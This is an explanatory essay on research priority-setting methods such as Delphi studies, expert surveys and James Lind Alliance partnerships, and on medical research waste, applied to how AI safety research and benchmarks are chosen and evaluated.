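# Research priority-setting methods from health and conservation, and what they offer AI safety

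## What research priority setting is, and how AI safety does it now

Research priority setting is a structured process for deciding which research questions or areas to study or fund first. Medical funders and charities use it to choose among unanswered questions about treatments, and conservation scientists use it for questions about species and habitats. The result is usually a list, sometimes ranked, which funders may follow or ignore. Researchers in AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, took up the practice late. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) presented *Expert Survey* as the first attempt to rank the field's technical research areas by quantified expert judgment.

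AI safety needs some such process partly because funding every area of research would be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues listed 105 areas of technical work, and their respondents proposed another 16. Spending $10 million on each of the 105, the survey's benchmark, would cost just over $1 billion. Even with that money, the field would have to choose between areas, because it is also short of people with the skills to do the work.

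Research effort gets divided among topics even when nobody decides how to divide it. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Three topics account for 72% of them: interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) at 34.9%, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) at 19.3%, and alignment training (training a model to behave as intended) at 18.2%. About 1% of the papers study people. This concentration might be sensible, or it might come from researchers following one another. Deciding which requires a judgment about the value of the next piece of work in each area, which a count of papers doesn't measure.

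Such judgments are unreliable because nobody knows in advance what research will yield. In *The Delphi Method*, a RAND report for the US Air Force, Dalkey (1969) sorted the inputs to policy decisions into knowledge, which has strong evidence behind it; speculation, which has little or none; and opinion, the broad range in between. Forecasts of a research programme's results are opinion at best. It can even be unclear whether the research will do more good than harm. One respondent to the 2025 survey worried that work in the survey's top-ranked area, forecasting what larger models will be able to do, might speed up dangerous capabilities enough to cancel the safety benefit.

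People also disagree about what they want research to achieve. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, polled their attendees and published 59 sets of answers as the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. Attendees who expected AI capable of automating over 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. Time will eventually settle the disagreement about dates, but respondents also disagreed about what would count as a bad outcome, and more data about AI would not resolve that. One thought that permanent human disempowerment might not in itself make the future bad, while another took the same phrase to mean a future in which few or none of our values survive.

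### Asking experts by a fixed procedure

When there isn't enough evidence, most priority-setting exercises use elicitation, which means collecting experts' judgments by a fixed procedure so that others can combine and check them. For example, an exercise might ask forty people to score the same research area from 1 to 5 against the same written definition. Informally asking a colleague which area looks promising doesn't count as elicitation because it follows no fixed procedure.

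The people who answer are called the panel, and the choice of panel affects the result. In the summit's case, the panel was the 59 attendees. A commenter on their results objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, and guessed that this group represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. Someone replying from the organisers' side accepted the point about selection but disputed how much the event's reading list had swayed the answers.

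Many priority lists involve no elicitation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, with Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev as lead writers. The writers synthesised proposals from existing reports, circulated the draft to a steering committee and to everyone at a conference in May 2026, and revised it through several rounds of written and spoken feedback. The document is meant to record points of broad agreement. Their account of the process describes no scoring, so readers cannot tell how strongly the contributors backed one priority over another, or who would have left a given priority out.

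Scores make that visible, and a simple argument supports pooling them for factual questions. Suppose a panel estimates a number, and we take the median, or middle answer. If the true value is above the median, then the median is closer to it than every answer below the median. The same holds in reverse. So the median is at least as accurate as half the panel, as Dalkey pointed out, and it usually does better.

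In the experiments Dalkey described, discussion made the group's answer worse more often than it made it better. He blamed the influence of whoever talks most (how much people talk has little to do with what they know), conversation that serves individual or group interests more than the problem, and the pressure to conform.

The Delphi method lets a panel share information without meeting. Panelists give anonymous ratings in repeated rounds and see the group's answers before rating again, so they can change their minds without backing down in front of colleagues. For example, a coordinator might privately ask twenty experts to estimate the year in which some technology will work. The coordinator sends back the median and the spread, perhaps with unsigned reasons, and asks everyone for a new estimate. After the final round, the coordinator reports the median as the group's answer.

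RAND tested this in 1968 in ten experiments on university students. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 people gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac-type questions. More often than not, anonymous feedback made the group estimates more accurate. Dalkey could measure accuracy because the questions had known answers. Interpretability has no known correct rank among research priorities to check estimates against. Setting priorities also involves value judgments, which Dalkey thought vaguer than factual estimates and treated separately.

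In the nominal group technique, people meet, rank items alone, discuss them in turn and rank them again. For example, eight members of a grants committee with twelve proposals would each rank the proposals privately, discuss them one at a time with everyone getting a say, and then privately rank them again for the chair to add up. The process fits into an afternoon, and members can question each other directly, but meeting brings back some of the social pressure.

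### The 2025 survey of AI reliability and security

O'Brien and colleagues used neither of these techniques. Their survey, which the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published in May 2025, was a single round of anonymous online rating. Respondents did not see each other's answers or hold a discussion.

The team first built a taxonomy of 105 research areas for people to rate, drawing mainly on a 2024 overview of open problems in the safety of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. The areas fall into 20 categories, which range from interpretability and robustness to hardware security, fairness and multi-agent interactions. About 15 experts then suggested additions, cuts and rewordings, and a small group tried out the survey in December 2024. The team included only technical work on a model or its immediate surroundings, so respondents did not rate governance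 or policy research.

Respondents first picked one or more categories that matched their expertise. For each area within a category, they read a short description and rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They could also answer "don't know" or skip the area.

- **Importance** was agreement that resolving the area's core challenges, and putting the solutions into practice, "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant the loss of more than 100 lives or an economic impact above $10 billion.
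- **Tractability** was agreement that an additional, targeted investment of about $10 million over the next two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements" on the area's underlying challenges.

For each area, O'Brien and colleagues averaged each set of ratings and multiplied the two averages to get a score they called "promise", with a maximum of 25. Multiplying favours areas that do well on both counts, so an area with two 4s scores 16, higher than the 15 for an area with a 5 and a 3.

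| Area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 | 1 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 | 2 |
| Oversight and monitoring of LLM agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 | 4 |
| Detecting and addressing unmeasured or latent capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 | 6 |
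| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 | 15 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 | 44 |

Access control here means restricting who and what can reach a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It has one of the highest importance scores in the survey but ranks 44th because respondents doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues chose that sum and period to suit funders making near-term decisions, and acknowledged that this disadvantages slower or more expensive work. They therefore listed areas of high importance but lower tractability separately, as candidates for larger programmes.

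The aim was to find which directions offer the most risk reduction per additional dollar. Promise is a proxy for this. A 5 for importance means strong agreement that solving the area would significantly reduce severe harm, but it doesn't show how large the reduction would be. The importance statement also assumes the core challenges are solved, while the tractability statement is only about measurable progress on them. Neither statement covers how much work is already under way.

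The team had picked example publications for each area, and it invited their first authors and some co-authors to take the survey. It found more people to invite through further literature searches and suggestions from specialists. This approach recruits people with a record in each area, but it also asks many of them to score the importance of their own field, a bias that O'Brien and colleagues want future surveys to address.

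Invitations to the survey went to 470 researchers on 21 December 2024 and to another 45 in February 2025, when some categories seemed underrepresented. Of those 515 people, 53 (10.3%) rated at least one area, although the published figure is 10.6%. About half of those who gave their background worked in academia, and only one person named government as their main affiliation. The main expertise was machine learning or computer science for 84% and public policy for 7%.

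The 53 respondents made 546 assessments, an average of about ten per person and 5.2 per area, but these were spread unevenly. Sixteen people rated the area on latent capabilities, while O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas unranked because they received fewer than three ratings on one or both questions. They describe the results as directional, given the small sample. The last answers came in on 4 March 2025, so the scores are also well over a year and a half old in a field that changes from month to month.

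### Two exercises from 2026

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a full Delphi study with a much larger panel of 272 experts from 37 countries. Of these, 214 finished all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from loss of privacy to AI-enabled weapons. Experts scored severity only for risks they knew something about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

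Each expert rated severity by spreading 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. An expert could therefore record that a risk was probably moderate but had a small chance of being disastrous; a single score from 1 to 5 could not show this. Before the second and third rounds, the panel saw histograms of everyone's ratings, summaries of the written reasons, and the unsigned reasons themselves. Each expert's earlier answers were filled in for them to revise.

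The panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, if organisations and governments added no new AI-specific safeguards. Dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5%. The ranking depended on the question. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, but twentieth by severity.

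This ranking of risks does not convert directly into a ranking of research. Research on a grave risk can still be a poor use of money if nobody knows how to make progress on it, or if a law would reduce the risk more. Saeri and colleagues write that their study did not address tractability, and suggest a separate Delphi study of which remedies work. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's public summary, accordingly draws only policy implications: stronger mitigations, enforceable rules and international coordination.

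Effort, a broader form of tractability, is central to the other exercise, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). It sets out an agenda for protecting AI systems from theft, sabotage and misuse, and for defending against attacks that use AI. RAND and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, led the work. Their researchers drew up 60 possible projects after five interviews, and a workshop of 14 people from industry, government and civil society helped tidy the list and extend it to 68. Workshop members individually rated each project's importance, then discussed their reasons in small groups. These are most of the steps in a nominal group technique, but the published method doesn't mention a second rating after the discussion.

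The team then converted the five-point importance scale into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of its scoring guide. This gives top ratings much more weight. If seven people give a project a 4 and three give it a 5, the average is 4.3 on the original scale and 37 on the converted one, and 30 of those 37 points come from the three top ratings. Seven other experts scored the effort each project would take, and researchers searched public sources for existing work. The team calculated cost-effectiveness as average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)). Dividing by existing efforts + 1 splits the credit equally, so a project that joins four others with the same goal gets a fifth of the value.

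Gekker and colleagues published separate top tens for importance and cost-effectiveness. After some merging of similar projects, only information sharing and a risk management framework for AI agents appear on both lists. A public hub of security resources ranks first for cost-effectiveness, with a score of 2.29, but scores just 8.75 for importance. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems ranks first for importance, with 46.89, and scores 0.18 for cost-effectiveness. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the most cost-effective items, such as shared resources and incident response practices, as foundational, while the most important tend to need government action or deep technical research.

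Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model's weights and data while they are in use, appears in both this agenda and the 2025 survey. The workshop placed it fourth for importance, and its cost-effectiveness was 0.02. In the survey it scored 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability, which put it 23rd. A funder would back it in either case on importance scores alone, but would probably start elsewhere if guided by promise or cost-effectiveness.

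## Wasted research in medicine, and whether AI safety has the same problem

A good list of priorities achieves little if researchers then design the studies badly or never publish them, as often happens in medicine. In *Avoidable waste in the production and reporting of research evidence*, Chalmers and Glasziou (2009) estimated that the world might be losing more than 85% of the benefit of its biomedical research to correctable problems. It was then spending over $100 billion a year on this research. Iain Chalmers had helped to establish the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that reviews medical evidence, and Paul Glasziou is a general practitioner and a professor of evidence-based medicine.

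Chalmers and Glasziou use "research waste" to mean research that loses its value because the question, design, publication or reporting was avoidably poor. A well-run trial showing that a drug doesn't work is useful to doctors, but it is wasted if nobody publishes the result. Their paper opened with a medical researcher who had myeloma, a blood cancer. Four randomised trials were relevant to his condition, but he had to decide on his treatment without their full results, which he still couldn't read years after the preliminary findings had appeared in conference abstracts.

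### Four stages of loss

Chalmers and Glasziou divided the life of a study into four stages, starting with the choice of question. They noted that public funding followed the burden of disease only modestly, if at all. Researchers also tended to study treatments other than those patients asked about, and sometimes measured the wrong outcomes. In rheumatoid arthritis, for example, researchers had assumed that pain was the most important symptom, but most patients were more concerned about fatigue.

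The next source of waste is poor design. More than half of studies went ahead without reference to systematic reviews of what was already known. Many also failed to guard against bias. In a trial, for example, the people recruiting patients shouldn't know which treatment the next patient will get, or they may steer healthier patients towards the treatment they favour. Among 234 trials in major medical journals, 18% hid this information inadequately and another 26% didn't make clear whether they had hidden it.

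Researchers then have to publish their results. A review of 79 follow-up studies found that only 53% of the research presented in conference abstracts had been published in full after nine years. Studies with disappointing results were less likely to be published in full, so anyone reading only the published trials would overestimate a treatment's benefits. Chalmers and Glasziou attribute the missing publications mainly to researchers and sponsors who never submitted their reports, and much less to journal editors who rejected them.

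Even a published report can be unusable if it leaves out details of the treatment or some of the results. A doctor who reads that a low-fat diet helped patients, for example, needs to know what the patients ate. Only around 60% of trial reports described the treatment well enough, although checking references and contacting the authors could raise that to 90%. Reports also omitted more than half of the outcomes that researchers had planned to measure.

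### How three halves make 85%

The 2009 article gave the calculation in a sentence. It drew so much disbelief that the pair set it out step by step seven years later. Glasziou and Chalmers (2016), in *Is 85% of health research really "wasted"?*, started with 100 projects. Researchers publish 50 of them. Of those 50, 25 have reports that others can use, and about half of those 25 are free of serious, avoidable design flaws. As a formula:

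usable share = (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.125

So 87.5% of projects fall short somewhere, which they rounded down to 85%.

Glasziou and Chalmers left the choice of question out of their formula because they found it hard to put a justifiable number on, so the 85% excludes the one stage that priority setting is supposed to improve. A funder can double the return on its money by picking questions that are twice as valuable or by raising the usable share of its research from an eighth to a quarter, and doing both would quadruple it. Raising the usable share may be easier for a funder whose grantees rarely publish.

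Some of the disbelief was about the size of the figure. In 2016 Glasziou and Chalmers put annual spending at $200 billion, and 85% of that is $170 billion. They admitted that they had reacted the same way. A more technical objection is that the losses can be multiplied only if they are independent. If the badly designed studies are mostly the ones that never get published, the formula counts the same failures twice. Glasziou and Chalmers answered that the evidence on poor reporting came only from published studies, so that step already allows for any overlap with non-publication. They did assume that design flaws and non-publication were independent, and cited a study of registered trials as evidence that the correlation was modest.

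It's easy to check how much the assumptions matter:

| Assumption | Usable projects per 100 | Waste |
|---|---|---|
| Half lost at each of the three stages | 12.5 | 87.5% |
| Same, but only 40% lost to poor reporting | 15 | 85% |
| Half lost at each stage, but the badly designed studies are exactly the unpublished ones | 25 | 75% |
| 30% lost at each stage | 34.3 | 65.7% |

Even if the badly designed projects were exactly the ones that went unpublished, three-quarters of projects would still be wasted. The result is more sensitive to the size of the losses, and the evidence for those came mainly from clinical trials. The 2009 article made its total conditional on the losses applying more generally. Glasziou and Chalmers later argued that preclinical laboratory research was at least as bad.

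The formula also treats every project as either fully usable or worthless. Doctors can still learn something from a trial report that leaves out one planned outcome, because it covers the others. The 85% is therefore better read as the share of projects with at least one serious, avoidable defect than as the share of value lost.

Researchers can still reverse some of the loss by publishing old trials and filling in missing details. Glasziou and Chalmers thought this might recover up to 75% of the waste, but by their own numbers the most it could recover is about 43%. If researchers published and fully reported every study, bad design would still spoil 50 of the 100, so the usable total would rise from 12.5 to 50. The salvage also has to happen fast, since data from old studies disappear at perhaps 7% a year.

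### The 2014 series and what came of it

In 2014 *The Lancet* ran five papers on how to reduce the waste. Macleod and colleagues (2014) introduced the problem by applying the 85% to the $240 billion the world spent on life sciences research in 2010, which gave about $200 billion wasted.

*How to increase value and reduce waste when research priorities are set* (Chalmers, Bracken and colleagues, 2014) was devoted to the choice of research questions. According to a summary by EASE (2014), an association of science editors, it recommended that funders be open about how they make decisions and have the existing evidence assessed systematically before they pay for more. It also called for research into how to improve the yield of basic research, which was more an admission of ignorance than advice. Chalmers and colleagues pointed out that some studies of basic mechanisms may never be relevant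 to human health, but funders had no reliable way to tell in advance which ones.

The series made 17 recommendations, addressed to funders, regulators, journals, academic institutions and researchers. A follow-up review, *Increasing value and reducing waste in biomedical research*, found that the series had started several important discussions and reached the agendas of several key players, and that there were some individual initiatives, but none of this shows that waste fell. Glasziou and Chalmers (2018), in *Research waste is still a scandal*, judged that medicine had made progress on the 85% but still had a long way to go. Measuring this progress would require estimating all three losses again on newer studies, because publication rates can improve while study design stays just as bad.

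### Questions and design in AI safety

The evidence on AI safety is patchier, and most of it concerns benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Benchmarks are public and easy to count, which is probably why people have studied them more than other safety research.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and sorted them by the kind of risk they test for. Of these, 170 test for known risks in predetermined ways, for example with a fixed list of prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. Another 33 search for new versions of known risks. Five test for failures that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely covered by safety tests, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data. Only two look for failures that nobody had anticipated.

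A split of 170 to two doesn't prove that researchers are asking the wrong questions, because testing a new model for known dangers is useful and it is hard to write tests for unanticipated failures. A better check would be to ask the people who are supposed to use the results, as medicine does. In AI safety, these include the staff who decide whether a model is fit to release.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, came close to doing this when they interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks. Those working in industry said their own safety evaluations relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, not published benchmarks. Participants often didn't know whether anybody used the benchmarks they had released. One had posted a benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference, but still couldn't say if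 any developer had adopted it. Interviews with five people recruited through professional networks and social media can't establish how common this is. But it is the same kind of mismatch that Chalmers and Glasziou described, and a larger survey of benchmark builders and users would be cheap to run.

There is more evidence on design. For 79% of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, the main or only result is the proportion of tests passed or failed, which doesn't reflect how bad each failure would be or how often it would come up. They illustrate the problem with an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Requests involving hate or toxicity were also almost three times as common in a large sample of real conversations. Multiplying the share of test prompts not refused by the frequency of such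 requests gives about 1.1 unrefused requests about self-harm per 100,000 queries and 6.9 involving hate or toxicity, a sixfold difference.

Yu and colleagues also found that 68% of the benchmarks test single exchanges, although people hold long conversations with these systems. Only 38% tie their definitions to an established framework, regulation or social standard. The team coded the benchmarks by hand and describes the exact counts as indicative. Some of these features are limits of scope more than flaws, since a test can measure single exchanges well without covering longer conversations.

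A more direct check is whether tests of the same thing rank models in a similar order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and compared the resulting rankings. After setting aside eight benchmarks with technical problems, they found that capability benchmarks with the same stated subject generally agreed, but safety benchmarks often didn't. Among benchmarks for bias, unsafe content detection and refusal of harmful requests, the correlation between two rankings was frequently close to zero or negative. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did.

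In one question from BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that we can't tell. A sexist model might answer "John", but so might a model that is merely bad at reasoning. Among the models tested, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

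Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. "Bias" may cover several different things, so two sound tests of it could disagree. Combining their scores is risky even if both tests are sound. HELM Safety, a public evaluation, averages five benchmarks into one number, and *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) notes that people commonly read this number as a measure of how safe a model is.

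Benchmarks outside safety have these weaknesses too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks of all kinds and found at least one weakness in nearly every paper. Only about half the papers discussed whether the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites the 16% figure as a reason not to base policy on benchmark scores alone.

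### Unpublished and unrepeatable work

Researchers enter medical trials in public registers, so anyone can estimate how much of this research goes unpublished by checking which registered trials led to papers. The same calculation for AI safety would need a list of the studies that companies start, which interviews can't provide. Li and colleagues' industry participants described systems of internal evaluation. Li and colleagues also cite earlier interviews, which found that companies rarely share such tools or let outsiders examine them. These findings suggest that a good deal of safety work stays private, but they don't show what proportion.

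Research that companies keep private isn't entirely wasted either. An internal test is useful if it stops a company from releasing a dangerous model. But other companies may repeat the test or miss the danger, and funders can't tell which questions have already been answered. This secrecy also affects any priority score that divides by existing effort, as the AI security agenda's does, because a search of public sources undercounts that effort wherever companies don't publish their work.

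Medical research reports need to describe treatments well enough for others to use them, and the nearest equivalent in AI safety is code that runs. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined the code for 31 safety benchmarks and found that only 39% ran without modification and 16% had flawless installation guides. Most of the code that didn't run can probably be repaired, much as medical reviewers recover missing details by writing to authors. But if each team makes its own repairs, teams may end up running slightly different tests under the same name. Popularity is a poor guide to quality, because adoption correlated with author prominence and with whether the code ran, but not with how well it met coding standards.

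Replication, in which a second team repeats a study to see if the result holds, would expose many of these problems, but it depends on good reporting. A 2017 post on the BMJ's blog pointed out that when two studies disagree, missing methods and unpublished results often make it impossible to work out why. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate 18 published studies of language models. None of those whose code could run reproduced in full, though the sample was small and didn't cover safety research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety findings need more checking than most, because a false sense of security could be catastrophic, and that they should stay provisional until other teams have tried hard to break them. It also says that independent replication is uncommon in mainstream AI, where researchers have little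 incentive to overturn published results. Neither work gives a replication rate for safety findings.

### More papers, and thinner ones

The 2009 article barely covers another form of waste, papers that add almost nothing. AI tools have made these much easier to write. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers before peer review, limited each person to two new submissions a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes the limit as a temporary measure while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Submissions had risen from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026.

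arXiv complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who slice one study into several articles, as Gault (2026) reported. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors were sending in a large number of poor papers. The cap didn't reverse the trend in its first month. October's total was 42,152, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

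More papers may also mean more science. Avasthi (2026) objects that a researcher with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days, and that the cap ties the pace of publication to the spare time of volunteer moderators. She reports that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, but the total doesn't show how much of that is padding or how much is safety research. The growth does affect any attempt to judge a field's effort by counting papers, as *Whose Safety?* did. If one study now yields three papers, a topic can look crowded when few people have worked on it.

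Glasziou and Chalmers multiplied figures like these to estimate waste in medicine, but the same method would not give a sound estimate for AI safety. Multiplying the 38% of safety benchmarks that have well-grounded definitions by the 39% that have code that runs gives 15%, and the implied waste of 85% matches the figure for medicine only by coincidence. The two percentages come from different sets of benchmarks, neither defect makes a benchmark worthless, and the calculation leaves out the publication rate. A real estimate would have to follow one group of safety projects from the first grant or internal proposal to the final report.

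### Failed experiments in a young field

Researchers in a new field can rightly reply that most exploratory work fails and that this is how a field learns. Chalmers and Glasziou would agree. In their formula, failing to publish a negative result is waste, but getting one is not. Unpublished negative results harm a young field more than an old one, because more of its ideas fail and more newcomers are likely to try the same ones. Suppose five teams each plan to spend three months on the same method for detecting deception in models, and the method doesn't work. If the first team publishes its result before the others start, it can save them a year of work in total.

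The reply is stronger against strict standards of design. Nobody can define "deception" or "bias" perfectly before studying it, and rough early tests help people find out what they disagree about. Some of the developers Li and colleagues interviewed saw disagreement between human raters as a defect to remove, while others thought it reflected real differences over what counts as safe. Requiring full validation of every quick test would slow this work and might stop some of it. Standards for choosing questions are hard to enforce for a similar reason. The 2014 series had no method for predicting which basic research would prove useful, and much interpretability research is basic in that sense.

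But a benchmark stops being exploratory once people use it as evidence that a product is safe. One of Li and colleagues' participants thought companies often publicise safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign, and another worried the scores give developers a false sense of safety. A test that measures the wrong thing can then do more damage than no test, since a good score may lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have examined more closely.

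## The James Lind Alliance: patients and clinicians agree a Top 10

The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative founded in 2004, helps patients, carers and clinicians agree which unanswered questions researchers should tackle first. It exists to improve the choice of research question, which was the first source of waste that Chalmers and Glasziou identified. Each exercise, called a priority setting partnership, usually covers one condition or area of care and ends with a Top 10. The first, on asthma, finished in 2007. *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* (Crocker, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports that over 150 partnerships had published their priorities.

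A study of knee arthritis from 2000 was one stimulus for the Alliance. It found that patients, rheumatologists, physiotherapists and GPs wanted better tests of physiotherapy, surgery and ways of coping. They had little enthusiasm for more drug trials, but drug trials made up the vast majority of published studies.

### One partnership from start to finish

The partnership on palliative and end-of-life care is a useful example because it reported numbers for every stage. *Setting research priorities for palliative and end-of-life care* (Hudson, Ashcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes how the partnership replaced a list from 2015. The field received about £6.5 million in 2022, or 0.23% of UK health research funding, so it can't afford many badly chosen studies.

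A steering group representing patients, carers and clinicians runs each partnership. It often has around 12 members, according to the James Lind Alliance's guidebook (2021). An independent adviser trained by the Alliance chairs the group. The adviser's role is to keep the process fair, which doesn't require expertise in the condition. The palliative care group had six patient and carer representatives, nine clinical representatives and six observers from research funders. Another 20 people, 17 of them bereaved relatives, advised it throughout.

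The partnership then opened a survey to anyone with personal or professional experience of the subject, asking what issues research should address to improve life for people with a serious, life-limiting illness and those close to them. The Alliance prefers this sort of wording to asking for "research questions", so that people who know nothing about research feel able to answer. It asks clinicians to recall times when they didn't know how to treat a patient, rather than to name areas that lack research.

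The survey drew 1,046 responses in three and a half months. The team excluded seven blank ones and seven from people who identified only as researchers. The remaining 1,032 contained 2,052 uncertainties, the Alliance's word for things that people want research to settle. The team removed 418 of these and sorted the other 1,634 into nine areas. An information specialist turned them into summary questions. A group of staff, professionals and people with personal experience then spent 12 hours revising the questions and ended up with 79.

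Before anyone votes, a partnership has to check that its questions are unanswered. A question counts as unanswered if no reliable, up-to-date systematic review addresses it, or if such a review shows that the answer is still uncertain. The James Lind Alliance suggests treating a review as up to date for three years. Hudson and colleagues found 292 relevant reviews published since 2015. None fully answered any of the 79 questions, and one question had a partial answer.

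A second survey, which drew 626 responses, shortened the list by asking people to rate each question on a four-point scale from very low to very high priority. The Alliance advises against rating scales at this stage because average scores tend to be close together, and suggests asking people to choose ten questions instead. Hudson and colleagues tried both formats and kept the ratings because their testers preferred them.

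Partnerships count patients' and clinicians' votes separately so that the larger group can't swamp the smaller one. In the standard method, each group's votes rank the questions, each question gets points for its rank, and the partnership adds the two groups' points. With 50 questions, first place is worth 50 points and last place is worth one. A question that patients rank first and clinicians rank 31st gets 50 + 20 = 70 points, while one that both groups rank tenth gets 41 + 41 = 82. This favours questions with moderate support from both groups, and a question that matters enormously to patients can drop out if clinicians rank it low.

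Some partnerships avoid this by taking each group's favourite questions. The palliative care team took the top 20 from people with personal experience and the top 20 from professionals. Sixteen questions were on both lists, so 24 went forward.

### The final workshop

Twenty people met in London in November 2024 to put the 24 questions in order. Eleven were health or social care professionals, five were caring for someone with a life-limiting illness and four were bereaved. They used a version of the nominal group technique, which in a standard Alliance workshop takes a day:

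1. Participants rank the questions at home. In small mixed groups, they take turns to explain which ones they put at the top and bottom.
2. Each group arranges a set of cards, one per question, until it has ranked them all. The backs of the cards can show how patients and clinicians voted in the survey.
3. The facilitators add up the groups' rankings, and the question with the lowest total goes first. A question ranked 2nd, 5th and 3rd by three groups (total 10) beats one ranked 1st, 1st and 9th (total 11).
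4. People move into new mixed groups and revise the combined order. The facilitators add up the rankings again.
5. Everyone discusses the result together and agrees the Top 10, with a vote if they can't reach consensus.

The palliative care workshop put the needs of people with dementia first, followed by better cooperation between the health service, social services and charities. Adequate pain relief came 22nd. Some questions moved a long way from their places in the survey:

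| Question | Survey rank, personal experience | Survey rank, professionals | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the needs of people with several health conditions | 33 | 20 | 5 |
| Managing restlessness, agitation and delirium | 8 | 24 | 18 |
| What stops people's wishes from being acted on | 30 | 6 | 19 |

The question about several health conditions only just reached the workshop, by placing 20th on the professionals' list, but it finished fifth. The discussion may have brought out something that hundreds of survey respondents had missed, or a few persuasive people in the room may have cared about it. We can't tell which from the published numbers. The James Lind Alliance accepts that different people on a different day might produce a different list. In defence of the workshop, it argues that survey respondents judge from what they already know, while workshop participants can also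 learn from one another.

### Who may vote

Patients, carers and clinicians may vote, and so may people who represent them, such as staff of patient charities. Researchers may vote only if they are also patients, carers or practising clinicians, and the same rule applies to the person leading the partnership. The Alliance also excludes drug companies and other businesses, and it doesn't let companies that could profit from the results fund a partnership directly.

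The James Lind Alliance gives two reasons. People might think that researchers and companies had a vested interest in the result, and both already have ways to influence what gets studied. The second reason would hold even if every researcher were impartial, because the Alliance wants to add voices that the usual process leaves out, and researchers choose most of the questions in that process.

Excluded researchers may still sit on the steering group, where they can advise on turning priorities into studies, and may watch the workshop without joining in. Partnerships have also worked with commercial providers, such as high street pharmacists, on these terms. The rule has an obvious gap, because a surgeon who researches an operation may vote on whether it deserves more research if she still treats patients and declares the interest.

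### Whether patients and clinicians want different research

This effort is worthwhile only if patients and clinicians want different studies than researchers do. Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, tested whether they do, using the first 14 partnerships. They classified the 126 treatments mentioned in 149 priorities, and those in 1,682 studies, mostly clinical trials, that recruited in the UK and were registered between 2003 and 2012.

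| Type of treatment | Partnership priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biological products | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | about 30% | 11% |
| Other, including exercise, psychological therapy, training, diet and mixed treatments | 59% | about 30% | 3% |

Even among non-commercial trials, the share of drugs was twice as high as in the priorities, so the mismatch isn't only due to drug companies testing drugs. One explanation is that drug trials are easier to design and interpret than trials of treatments such as psychological therapy. Another is that some questions never occur to researchers. A leading respiratory researcher thought that, without the partnership, nobody would have identified breathing exercises as a popular topic in asthma.

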